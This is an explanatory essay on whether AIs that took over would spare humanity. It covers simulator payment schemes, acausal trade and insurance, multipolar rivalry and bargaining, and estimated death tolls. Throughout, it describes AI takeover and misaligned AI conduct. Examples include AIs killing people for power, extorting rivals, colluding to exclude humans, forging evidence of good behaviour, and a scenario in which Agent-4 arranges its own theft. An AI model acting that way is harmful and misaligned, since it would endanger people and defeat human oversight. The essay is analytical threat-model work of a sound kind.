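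An AI's need for workers might protect people while its industry was still small, when sparing them would set it back the most. This delay could save lives if the AI cared slightly about people, since it might then spare them later, when doing so would be less of a setback. But human labour would probably stop being useful too early to help much. New workers take about 20 years to grow up, which is too slow for an industry that doubles every year, so robots would have to replace most people before the fastest growth began. The AI would then have little practical reason to protect people during the years when its factories were heating the planet.

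## Payment from aliens, simulators or other worlds

An AI that had taken over might spare people because it expected someone outside Earth to reward it. The reward could come from aliens it met later, from a civilisation simulating its world, or from people in a part of reality it could never reach. Since sparing humanity would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's resources, even a small or doubtful reward might be enough. But nobody has evidence that any of these beings exist.

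### Cooperation without contact

In acausal trade, agents that can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. Suppose Alice lives in a universe full of marble and Bob in one full of water. Alice wants gardens to exist, no matter where, and Bob wants statues. If each can predict the other accurately and will help only someone who would help in return, Alice carves statues and Bob plants gardens, though neither ever sees what the other has made.

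Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on similarity between agents. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from the idea that the universe is probably vast or infinite and so probably contains distant beings who make decisions much as people do. If one of them decides to help others with different aims, its decision is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are deciding the same thing. All of them can gain from this if their projects have diminishing returns. An AI that reasoned this way might spare people for the sake of distant beings who would want it to.

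An AI that only suspects it is in a simulation may still have a reason to treat people well, in case whoever runs the simulation rewards it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows how such doubt can support cooperation. Two agents play a game in which each can gain by betraying the other, but first they watch a simulation of themselves playing it, in which the simulated agents can watch a further simulation, and so on. No agent can tell whether it is real. Since betrayal brings a gain only in reality, and any given agent is very likely to be simulated, both can do best by cooperating. These agents know that the simulations exist, but an AI that had taken over Earth would have to guess.

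### From threats to payments

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this kind of doubt to protect humanity. According to *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), Nelson promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't simulated.

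*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a page on Nelson's blog, discusses a similar argument that the philosopher Adam Elga made in 2004 about a human villain, Dr Evil. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr Evil should let himself be deterred. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the use of this method on AIs "anthropic capture".

Nelson's version includes a threat, which an AI might have good reason to ignore. In *How to deter a rogue AI*, a forum discussion of the idea, one commenter would answer any simulator who threatened torture with "Bring on the torture!" Another suggested that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Nelson's simulated copies of the AI would then have done the same.

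### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposed offering payment instead. A civilisation that had solved alignment and spread through space would simulate many societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool an AI barely able to take over the world.

If an AI took over one of these societies, the simulators would watch what it did. To earn the reward, it would have to leave people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrite its own code so that it could never change its mind. It would have to make this change before it became intelligent enough to work out whether its world was real. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed people, or that investigated first, could expect at most a server to run on.

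Suppose an AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks it has a probability p of being in such a simulation. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it is not. It should therefore spare Earth if

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

which is about 9%.

p depends on how many simulations the successful civilisations run. Suppose 1% of civilisations like ours solve alignment, AIs take over the other 99%, and each successful civilisation runs ten simulations. There are then ten simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so an AI should put its chance of being simulated at 10/109, or 9.2%, just above the threshold. Each successful civilisation gives away 100 planets and saves 99 Earths.

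A single simulation with a reward of 100 planets would work equally well on an AI that cares only about its expected number of planets. The AI would put its chance of being simulated at 1%, but its expected gain of one planet would still exceed its expected loss of 0.99. Soares and Greenblatt both pointed out in the comments that the number of simulations therefore doesn't matter. If the survivors could predict the AI's behaviour in some other way, they wouldn't need simulations, and the scheme would be ordinary acausal trade. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of ideally rational AIs. He kept the simulations because a newly powerful AI might ignore a bargain with worlds it could never reach, yet still worry that it was probably in a simulation.

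The scheme works only if people ask for very little. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an AI with insatiable goals might act as if its world were real even if it thought this unlikely, because it could achieve much more in a real one. If people demanded half the universe, an AI that was 99% sure it was simulated would still expect to lose 0.5% of the universe by agreeing. A payment of ten planets wouldn't make up for that loss, which is about 100 million galaxies.

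Matolcsi recognised that sparing people might delay an AI's expansion and so lose it much more than one planet. He estimated that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, including any territory lost to expanding aliens. The simulators would have to promise more than that, but he thought enough people would be willing to give that much.

Matolcsi hoped for a better bargain with AIs that care only about their own survival. The simulators would guarantee the survival of any such AI that handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give one that merely spared people a 50% chance of surviving, and give one that harmed them unnecessarily at most a 25% chance. Greenblatt objected that other simulators could make competing demands on the same AI, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail.

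### Could the survivors afford it?

Soares had rejected several weaker versions of this idea in an earlier essay, and he argued with Matolcsi at length about the new one. His main objection was that there might be too few survivors to pay. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. People in branches where alignment succeeded could therefore pay AIs in branches where it failed. But if humanity were 75 even-odds quantum events away from success, it would succeed in only

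2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / (3.8 × 10²²)

of the branches. Ord's estimate for the reachable universe is between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even if the survivors gave away every star they had, they could offer between about 0.03 and three stars for each lost Earth.

Soares stressed that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean people succeed in 20% of branches. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi should think it 50% likely to be even, but the digit is the same in every branch. Similarly, humanity might fail in almost every branch, even though nobody can yet tell whether it will.

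Ord's figures for delay show how rare success could be before the survivors ran out of money. To match what the AI would lose in every failed branch, the survivors would have to give up

share lost by the AI × (failed branches / successful branches)

| Branches where people succeed | Share of survivors' resources needed for a month's delay | For a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 trillionths | 0.18 billionths |
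| One in 100 | 1.5 billionths | 18 billionths |
| One in a million | 0.0015% | 0.018% |
| One in ten billion | 15% | 180%, so impossible |

This assumes that the AI values each extra galaxy equally, and that it trusts the survivors to pay.

Greenblatt replied that Soares's choice of career implied better odds than 2⁻⁷⁵. He assumed that Soares's work lowered the chance of takeover by at least one in ten billion, since otherwise Soares should probably be doing something else. A tiny quantum difference some 35 years earlier could have determined whether someone equally useful was born. The chance of success across branches should therefore be at least roughly one in ten billion, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. According to the table, though, survivors that rare could barely pay for a month, and Greenblatt agreed that this would make trade difficult.

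Soares accepted that 75 quantum events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, when they could change who was born. He was unsure whether they would be enough if they started today. He thought they would almost certainly not be enough for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching.

He also saw a problem with relying on branches that split from ours earlier. People in branches that split off recently would be the most likely to care about us in particular, but nearly all of them would have died too. Survivors would be more common in earlier branches, but they would have many more lost populations to rescue.

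### Would they know whom to pay, and would they bother?

Soares also objected that survivors wouldn't know what the AIs in other branches wanted. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could choose at random from the AIs that people might have built. If a thousand kinds of AI were equally likely, each would receive a thousandth of the payments, but it would also have taken over only a thousandth of the failed worlds.

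Soares then argued that the survivors would mostly pay AIs that never existed in any branch. He compared the problem to working out the current arrangement of gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. A plausible arrangement is easy to describe, but it is extremely hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. The AIs that the survivors imagine might be just as far from the real ones, and a real AI could then conclude that it was almost certainly not in a simulation.

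He withdrew this argument after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet about it. Matolcsi had persuaded him that the survivors could search their own part of space for evolved species about to launch a misaligned AI, and use those real cases as their sample.

The survivors might still prefer to use their resources for something else. Soares guessed that one large universe of happy people would be more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make it a mistake to give up planets in one branch to save Earth in another. Matolcsi conceded that the trade is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to maximise total happiness. But he thought many people would gladly give up a few distant planets to stop their friends and children from being killed, and they could do so without everyone else's agreement.

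The people who make that promise today may change their minds once they are safe. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that, a million years after surviving, he would no longer think it worth giving up ten good planets. One commenter replied that nothing people do now could bind their future selves, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money.

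An AI doesn't need to be certain that the simulators would pay. If it thought they had a 50% chance of paying, the expected reward would fall from ten planets to five, and it would spare Earth if p were above 1/6. Shlegeris advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade might also expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi weakened his pledge, saying he would support the scheme if nobody found a serious problem with it.

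Rogue AIs could also reward each other for ignoring people. One commenter imagined an AI that wipes out humanity, then runs its own simulations in which it rewards younger AIs for wiping out humanity too. Matolcsi doubted that such an AI would outbid humanity. People might give ten planets for Earth because they care about Earth in particular, but an AI that values all planets equally would never give ten for one.

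### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt preferred to think of the deal as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will lose control of AI would agree that those that keep control will rescue those that lose it. They wouldn't need to make contact, as long as each would follow the agreement and could predict that the others would too.

He gave the example of three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of AI takeover. The inhabitants would give up as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If any one planet keeps control, it pays the AIs on the others to spare their creators. The inhabitants of each planet then survive unless all three planets fail, so their chance of survival rises from 50% to

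1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Soares objected that competent civilisations wouldn't join on those terms, because they could think harder and discover that they were likely to succeed. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks healthy people to share an insurance policy, and said that such a person has to rely on charity. Greenblatt replied that people would want to buy the policy at the age of ten, before they knew whether they would smoke.

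The dispute is over whether an agent should keep to a deal it would have wanted before it learned how things turned out. A successful civilisation has no reason to pay if it considers only what it gains now, but it does pay if it follows the policy that would have looked best before it knew the result. Soares accepts that a rational agent can have reason to make such payments, but he thinks competent civilisations would find better uses for the resources, such as buying off the AIs that had come close to destroying them in their own history.

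The value of insurance also depends on whether civilisations fail together. If the three planets in Greenblatt's example always failed or succeeded together, their chance of survival would stay at 50%. Soares thought failures might be very closely correlated, because alignment could be too hard for any civilisation like ours. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in 1,000 similar civilisations would keep control. On Ord's figures, those survivors could match the resources that all the others would lose to a month's delay by giving up about 15 billionths of their own.

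Another participant in the debate guessed that insurance would give people about a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent if no simpler reason for sparing them had worked. They gave about 15% to something resembling evidential cooperation in large worlds, and 10% to related schemes. All three figures are based on intuition.

### Selling people to aliens

An AI could also engage in ordinary trade with aliens it met while spreading through space. Soares thinks this is more likely to affect what happens to people than any insurance scheme. He argues that Matolcsi's plan becomes much the same thing if it relies on successful civilisations finding real AIs in their own part of space. Such a civilisation could hide from an AI and promise it two stars if it left one to its creators, but it would be simpler for the civilisation to introduce itself, buy the creators from the AI for one star,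 and give the creators the other.

The AI would only need to record people's brains before they died to have something to sell. The records would take up very little material, so the AI could keep them even if it thought a sale was unlikely. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have reached Earth already. Even if they and the AI travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, the AI might have to keep the records for about 50 million years before they met.

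This gives the AI a reason to preserve information about people, but little reason to leave them alive on Earth. Some survivors in Matolcsi's scheme might also find it easier to recreate people themselves than to pay a distant AI. One of his readers suggested that the survivors could simulate people who were about to die, then take them out of the simulation and let them live. Whether any of this counts as survival depends partly on whether being uploaded does.

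An AI might have a stronger reason to treat living people well if aliens would judge it by how it behaved. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has been good to its creators, and promises that humanity will treat the aliens' AIs the same way. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence* similarly argued that an AI's wish to control the whole universe would affect how others saw it.

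Turchin argues that an AI should be willing to use a millionth of its resources to treat people well if this raises its own chance of survival by more than a millionth. That might happen if the AI met aliens strong enough to hurt it. But the aliens would also have to learn how it had treated people, and an AI with millions of years to prepare could forge the evidence. Keeping a few contented humans to show visitors might also take fewer resources than sparing all eight billion.

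### What the buyers might want

Aliens who paid for people might use them for experiments or keep them as pets to alter to their liking, rather than free them. Soares expects kind buyers to be a small minority, so anyone who woke up after a sale should expect something strange rather than nice. He concedes that some aliens might buy people to honour an agreement like Greenblatt's, which would give them a reason to ask what the people wanted.

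Greenblatt doubted that hostile or eccentric buyers would stop kind ones from getting what they wanted, because an AI can copy a stored mind repeatedly. A buyer who wanted to give people a good life could buy one copy even if someone else had bought another. But the kind buyer couldn't prevent the other sale without paying for an exclusive right. Copying therefore makes it more likely that some version of a person lives well, and also that another version suffers.

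Simulators might also have different aims, such as studying AI takeovers, and no interest in rewarding mercy. If there were many possible simulators who wanted incompatible things, an AI might ignore them all and do what it would have done in the real world. Matolcsi thinks successful descendants of humanity, or of a similar species, would be among the most obvious simulators to consider. An AI wondering who would recreate this period of history might well think of them first.

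He thinks his argument is a strong case against putting the chance that AI will kill literally everyone above 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another online supplement to their book, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Soares is willing to add that aliens might buy recordings of the dead, but he doesn't think every public warning needs to mention this.

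### Deciding before it is too late

These arguments can protect people only if an AI accepts one of them before it makes Earth unlivable. Nelson's list of things that could go wrong starts with the possibility that an AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. An AI might also reject the idea. Matolcsi admits that some people who are extremely shrewd about politics would never give up anything for simulators they had never seen, and an AI might have the same attitude.

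Greenblatt pointed out that an AI would have to make its biggest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, when it might still be bad at predicting distant civilisations. If its early decisions didn't depend on whether those civilisations would pay, the civilisations would have no reason to offer payment. A simple public promise might help, because even a fairly young AI could read it and understand what its simulators would want.

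An AI that was unsure about aliens or simulators might spare people for now, because it could change its mind later but could not undo extinction. However, it could keep many of its options open by recording everyone's brain and then using Earth as it liked. To discourage this, Matolcsi would give the AI only two planets for uploading people, compared with ten for leaving them alone. An AI that expected to sell the recordings to aliens would not have this incentive to keep people physically alive.

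Payment, like slight caring, would do little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, so an AI that killed half of humanity would lose five of its ten planets. If the killing raised its chance of winning the real universe by one in a million, it would gain 20,000 galaxies on average. Even an AI that was 99% sure it was simulated would expect to gain 200 galaxies from the killing and lose about five planets.

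## What changes if several AIs take over

People who argue that an AI could spare humanity at almost no loss usually assume that it rules alone. But power might end up divided among several AIs with different aims, which researchers call a multipolar takeover. With more AIs, it is more likely that at least one cares whether people live, but rivalry between them could mean they lose far more by sparing people.

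One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares wrote as if a single AI would be in charge, which the commenter thought unlikely. Another put the chance of several competing groups, rather than a single ruler, at no more than 80%. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, one company dominates the American industry. In the project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors start 2027 only a month behind the leading company, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead in early 2026.

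### The chance that at least one AI cares

Suppose that five AIs take over together and that each has a 30% chance of caring slightly about people. These numbers are only an illustration. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI cares is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If all five have the same training and end up with the same values, the probability stays near 30%, because either all of them care or none do.

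The truth probably lies between these extremes, since different companies use similar methods and nobody knows how well those methods instil kindness. Suppose it is equally likely that current methods produce a caring AI 55% of the time or 5% of the time. Each AI still has a 30% chance of caring, but the probability that at least one of the five does falls to about 60%.

There are good reasons to expect AIs to resemble each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' values grow more alike as the models get larger. Companies can also copy each other's work. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese system Deep-1 is a modified version of Agent-2, a stolen American model that is also an ancestor of the misaligned Agent-4. Another company trains its AI with the help of a competitor's research. Five AIs with this much shared history might give people only two or three independent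 chances, which would put the probability that at least one AI cares about them at 51% or 66%.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous motives. If each of five AIs had an independent 5% chance of wanting people dead, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. One ambitious AI is also enough to start a fast industrial expansion. Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a lazy AI might build a more energetic one to do its work, so even a group of AIs that were all content with little might not remain so.

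### What a caring AI would need from the others

An AI that shares power with others can't spare Earth on its own. The others would also have to limit their heat and pollution, so it would need to persuade them, force them or offer them something in return.

In peacetime, the caring AI could probably compensate the others for a delay without giving up much. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about 15 trillionths of the reachable universe. If the caring AI held a fifth of all power and compensated the other four for their losses, it would give up about 75 trillionths of its own share. An AI with 2% of all power would still give up less than a billionth, but one with 1% would give up 1.5 billionths, which might be more than a slightly caring AI would accept.

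If several AIs take over and only one cares about people, the others could demand much more for sparing Earth than they would lose by sparing it. If they knew that the caring AI would give up a thousandth of its resources to save people, any of them could threaten to ruin the planet unless it received nearly that much. The caring AI would have to meet the demands of every AI that made this threat, because a single one could make Earth unlivable. It might refuse in order to discourage such threats, and people could die if a rival then carried one out.

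Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a possible defence against extortion called a surrogate goal. Designers would make their AI respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what they value. An extortionist could then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would die if the extortionist carried out the threat. For this to work, extortionists would have to accept the substitute, and the AI would have to adopt the surrogate goal before anyone made a threat.

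A rival AI might also refuse any trade. One that wanted Earth in particular for a data centre might not accept a distant star instead, and one at war might fear that any delay would lead to its defeat.

### Why a month matters in a race

A single ruler loses very little by waiting a month, because nobody can overtake it. If an AI has rivals of equal size that double every D days, and it stops growing for d days, it falls to

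2^(−d/D)

of their size. The growth rates in this table are illustrations, and a month is 30 days.

| Length of pause | Rivals double every week | Rivals double every month | Rivals double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |
| One week | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| One month | 5% | 50% | 94% |

If several AIs of equal size each double every month, one that pauses for a month ends up half as large as each rival. It stays half as large if it then resumes growing at the same rate as they do.

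Suppose five equal AIs will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses and ends up half the size of each of the others, it would get 0.5 out of 4.5, or 11%, instead of 20%. It would lose 44% of its potential share, about 30 billion times the fraction a single ruler would lose by pausing.

An AI that cared only slightly about humans would accept almost no delay in such a race. If the AIs doubled in size every month, one willing to end up a billionth smaller than its rivals could pause for about four thousandths of a second. One willing to end up a thousandth smaller, the point at which Greenblatt's "large" motives begin, could pause for about an hour.

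An AI could protect some people without stopping completely. For example, it could use 1% of its industry to build shelters and stay about 1% behind its rivals. That is much less than giving up half its size, but still ten million times more than a billionth.

An AI that paused alone might not save anyone, because the other four would keep heating the planet. If all five paused together, none would fall behind, and each would lose only about 15 trillionths of what it expected to get. Whether people die because of the rivalry therefore depends largely on whether the AIs can agree to pause.

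Greenblatt makes a similar exception in the Redwood Research notes. He thinks a small motive to keep people alive could fail if AIs were in a massive industrial race, couldn't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by protecting people. This is one reason he gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, so adjusting his estimates for rivalry could count the same danger twice.

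### Would the AIs fight?

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, ahead of killing by weak AIs, hostile preferences and complete indifference. He argues that developing a couple of days faster would hardly increase the AIs' total resources, but it could give one of them a much larger share. AIs at war might also seize resources that people need to live.

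The effect of a two-day delay depends on how fast the AIs grow. An AI that fell two days behind its rivals would be only about 5% smaller than them if they all doubled every month, but 75% smaller if they doubled every day. Even a 5% disadvantage could be decisive if the stronger side won everything, but not if defence was easy or the AIs divided resources roughly in proportion to their size.

Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would end such a conflict quickly. If Soares is right, one AI would soon rule alone, and it would again need only a small share of its resources to spare any survivors. But a short war could kill billions of people if the AIs fought it with nuclear weapons or pathogens.

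War also wastes resources that both sides could have divided, so intelligent AIs have a reason to avoid it. Clifton explains how they might overcome the hidden information and unreliable promises that lead humans to fight. Two AIs could give each other copies of themselves to inspect. If an AI wanted to hide a weakness, the copies could examine each other in isolation and report only what was needed to reach a deal. The AIs could also jointly build a successor whose only aim was to carry out their treaty.

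The AI Futures Project imagines an even closer alliance. Agent-4 gets Chinese hackers to steal a copy of it, then reveals its situation to Deep-1, another misaligned AI. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one interdependent system that runs through the whole company, so that neither can easily betray the other.

These methods might arrive too late. Clifton points out that AIs could learn to start destructive wars before they learned to inspect each other or build a trustworthy successor. Even an AI that could make itself more transparent might fall behind while doing so, and a rival could hand over a fake copy. AIs may therefore be worst at making agreements just after a takeover, which is also when sparing people is hardest.

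### How bargaining could fail

AIs that can make unbreakable promises could still end up fighting. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Before they negotiate, each can bind itself to bargaining rules. Alice's rule might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than 50%, and she fights if they can't agree.

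If Bob has committed to demanding 70%, their demands add up to 120%. Each may have hoped the other would ask for less, but neither can now back down. An AI could try to avoid being bullied by refusing to learn what its rival has committed to, since a threat can't influence an AI that doesn't know about it. If both AIs did this, they would be more likely to lock in demands that clash.

Clifton suggests that AIs could commit to a series of fallback procedures, so that if their first demands were incompatible, they would try another way of dividing the resource before fighting. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes conditions under which such procedures would leave no AI worse off than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. These results depend on assumptions that the researchers still want to relax or understand better.

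For people, what the AIs agree to matters as much as whether they agree. Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. If none of the AIs cares about humanity, a settlement that kills every human can still be efficient by this standard. A fight between two AIs could also ruin Earth's farmland while destroying little that either of them wanted.

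### A settlement that leaves people out

Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that it makes little difference whether there is one AI or many. Several AIs could agree to split the universe, including whatever they gained by taking apart the biosphere, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. The commenter thought the AIs could trade unless their preferences were directly opposed.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, similarly argues that 20 superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people. Its reason is that people can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code, so they can't join agreements that depend on doing so.

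Others doubted that AIs would agree so easily. One pointed out that coordination is hard for reasons that apply to AIs as well as people, and that people might have AI tools to help them negotiate. A critic of the idea that AIs would unite against humanity questioned why systems owned by different companies would let each other inspect their code. These objections are stronger before a takeover than after it, when the companies would no longer control their AIs.

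Colonial history suggests that rivals can dispossess a weaker group while fighting each other. The commenter who gave at most an 80% chance of several competing groups noted that colonial powers, and even individuals within the conquistadors' expeditions, constantly fought each other. The commenter expected competing AIs to behave similarly, first disempowering people and eventually negotiating a peace among themselves. Colonial conquests left some populations alive and destroyed others, so they are evidence about who would hold power rather than who would survive.

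People could survive even if they had no part in the negotiations. If an AI with enough power cared about them, it could demand their survival as part of any settlement. Without such an AI, their survival would depend on the others seeing some practical advantage in sparing them.

### Agreements that could protect people

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a treaty that limits the AIs. Agent-4 may use at most 25% of the resources in space, and Deep-2, a more advanced version of Deep-1, at most 50%. Companies and other human institutions distribute the rest, for example by selling rights to mine asteroids. A separate superintelligence, Consensus-1, enforces the limits with robotic police.

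The treaty doesn't show that indifferent AIs would be generous, because people in the scenario have their own AI, Elara-3, which looks increasingly trustworthy as the contest begins. If people kept a quarter of space under an agreement that the AIs honoured, the outcome would not be a full takeover either. A critic on the AI Futures Project site doubted that people would remain in charge under Consensus-1. An enforcer strong enough to restrain two superintelligences could easily overrule the people it was meant to protect.

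A treaty among AIs that had taken all power could be simpler. They might agree to keep heavy industry away from Earth, or to expand more slowly until people were in shelters. The agreement would have to prevent cheating. Suppose five equal AIs agree to a month's pause, but one secretly keeps growing and doubles in size. Its share of the total would rise from 20% to 33%. If the others destroyed it whenever they caught it, it would gain on average by cheating unless they had at least a 40% chance of catching it:

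(1 − 0.4) × 33% ≈ 20%

Hidden factories might be hard to find, especially in space. An AI might also cheat because it expected the others to cheat. New AIs could arise that had never accepted the treaty, and an AI that became much stronger than the rest could demand new terms.

AIs might protect people's land as part of a broader rule against seizing territory. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) argues that property rights depend on a commitment to punish theft even when the punishment costs more than the theft. Its example is Britain's defence of the Falkland Islands, which might not have been justified on a narrow calculation but could deter other attacks. Similarly, an AI might defend Earth to show that it would defend everything else it had promised to protect.

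But the AIs could leave people out of the rule, much as Filan suggested in reply to Assadi's argument about property. The essay defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans when others are hostile, and people would no longer have that ability after a takeover. Their safety would depend on stronger parties continuing to find the rule useful.

Concern for reputation could give those parties a further reason to include people. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight asked whether Bernard Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. The other billionaires might be less willing to trade with him after he betrayed someone who had done so much for him. The reader had in mind AIs from other civilisations, but rival AIs on Earth would also be watching. Other readers replied that a superintelligence would see people as incapable of negotiating,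 more like rocks than partners. If it killed them, the other AIs would then learn very little about how it treated anyone able to retaliate.

### Could competition squeeze people out over decades?

An agreement that protected people at first might not last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, published in October 2025, makes deliberately optimistic assumptions: superintelligence is somewhat nice, defences stop any AI from suddenly seizing control, and Earth begins as a protected zone. It also assumes that nobody has fully solved alignment and that no single authority governs the Solar System. The essay still forecasts that most biological humans will be gone within 10 to 80 years.

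The argument relies on selection. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and some will claim resources faster than others. Their descendants will tend to do the same and will own a growing share of the total. Suppose kind AIs start with 99% of all industry and double it every 12 months, while ruthless AIs start with 1% and double theirs every 10 months. The ruthless AIs would catch up in about 33 years.

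While plenty of material is unclaimed, the kind AIs can leave Earth alone without losing much. Once the AIs have claimed the rest of the Solar System and begun competing for the stars, Earth becomes one of the few nearby places left to take. The essay borrows part of this argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries, leaving a surplus that people can spend on helping strangers or on beautiful buildings. If AIs multiplied until they used everything available, those that spent resources on people would be at a disadvantage.

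The essay also uses historical examples, such as Europe's division of Africa, to show that beings with roughly human morality can treat weaker groups terribly when they want what those groups have. It also draws on the video game *Factorio*, in which the player builds factories on an alien planet. The author tried to avoid harming the native creatures and spent a long time looking for oil that wasn't under one of their colonies. But expanding the factory still led to fighting, and the author was very tempted to destroy a nearby settlement. The example illustrates how a weak preference for leaving others alone can come under repeated pressure, though a game can't show how an AI would behave.

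The most direct reply is that intelligent AIs would see this coming and agree to prevent it. The essay accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem, but only if the AIs acted early. AIs might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so many generations of AIs could pass during a year's delay. If each generation had a 5% chance of losing its concern for people, that concern would survive 50 generations only about 8% of the time.

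This calculation depends heavily on how carefully AIs pass on their values. If the chance of losing the concern were 0.1% per generation, it would survive 50 generations about 95% of the time. Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario works hard to make its successors share its aims, and a kind AI would have the same incentive. But less caring competitors could still grow faster, so a kind AI would also need an agreement or enough power to restrain them.

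Another reply is that competition hasn't always made powerful societies crueller. A commenter pointed to decolonisation as possible evidence that moral reflection can also change how they behave. Empires gave up most of their colonies, but colonised people resisted, and holding territory often became expensive. People living under superintelligent AIs would have much less power to resist.

A very patient AI might keep its concern for people from being selected against by expanding as ruthlessly as its competitors and acting on that concern only after all the AIs had reached a secure agreement. But the people it cared about might be dead by then if it made no sacrifices for them during the competition.

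## Putting the estimates together

Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes give a probability for each way an AI takeover could kill people and combine these probabilities. He concludes that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and said he first wrote them to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did.

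### What the model counts

Greenblatt counts an outcome as takeover only if the AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of people controls them. This excludes a dictator who steals a powerful AI and conquers the world with it. Greenblatt also excludes power gained through deals that AIs honour, and futures in which digital people, such as copies of human minds, hold an appreciable share of power.

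His figures for death include people who are drastically altered without their consent, and people who are forcibly uploaded and would still object on reflection, perhaps because of what happens to the copy afterwards.

Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead, in this sense, within 300 years of it. It does not count as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something inhuman. Greenblatt also ignores unrelated humans an AI might simulate later.

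### From motives to deaths

Greenblatt starts with a roughly 70% chance that people survive industrial expansion, which he gets by multiplying an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to spare them by an 80% chance that such a motive is enough. He thinks a much stronger motive is 30% likely, so he lowers the chance that the AIs' motive is not enough from 20% to 15%, which raises the chance of survival to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. After allowing for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction.

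He then estimates the average death toll from expansion at about 30% of humanity. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, the other takeovers with a high death toll contribute about seven, and the remaining takeovers contribute about seven more. These figures imply that expansion kills about 70% of people when the toll is high but someone survives, and about 9% when the toll is low.

Hostile motives add an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. Killing to gain or keep power claims another 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, in the cases where expansion does not cause extinction. The chance of extinction from all three causes is therefore about

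15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%) ≈ 23%

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The average share of people killed is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51, or about half

Greenblatt doesn't show how he arrived at the 35%, but his other figures support it. On average, 70% of people survive expansion and 75% survive killing for power. If hostile motives kill everyone in half of the 8% of cases and three-quarters of people in the other half, 93% survive them on average. Multiplying the three survival rates gives 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49, so about 51% of people die on average.

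This average is compatible with very different chances of mass death. If exactly 35% of people died in every takeover without extinction, the chance that more than half of humanity died would be only 25%. If just over half of people died in some of those takeovers and nobody died in the others, the chance could be almost 78%. Christiano's implied one half is the probability that most people die, not the average share who die, so the two forecasts agree less closely than they seem to.

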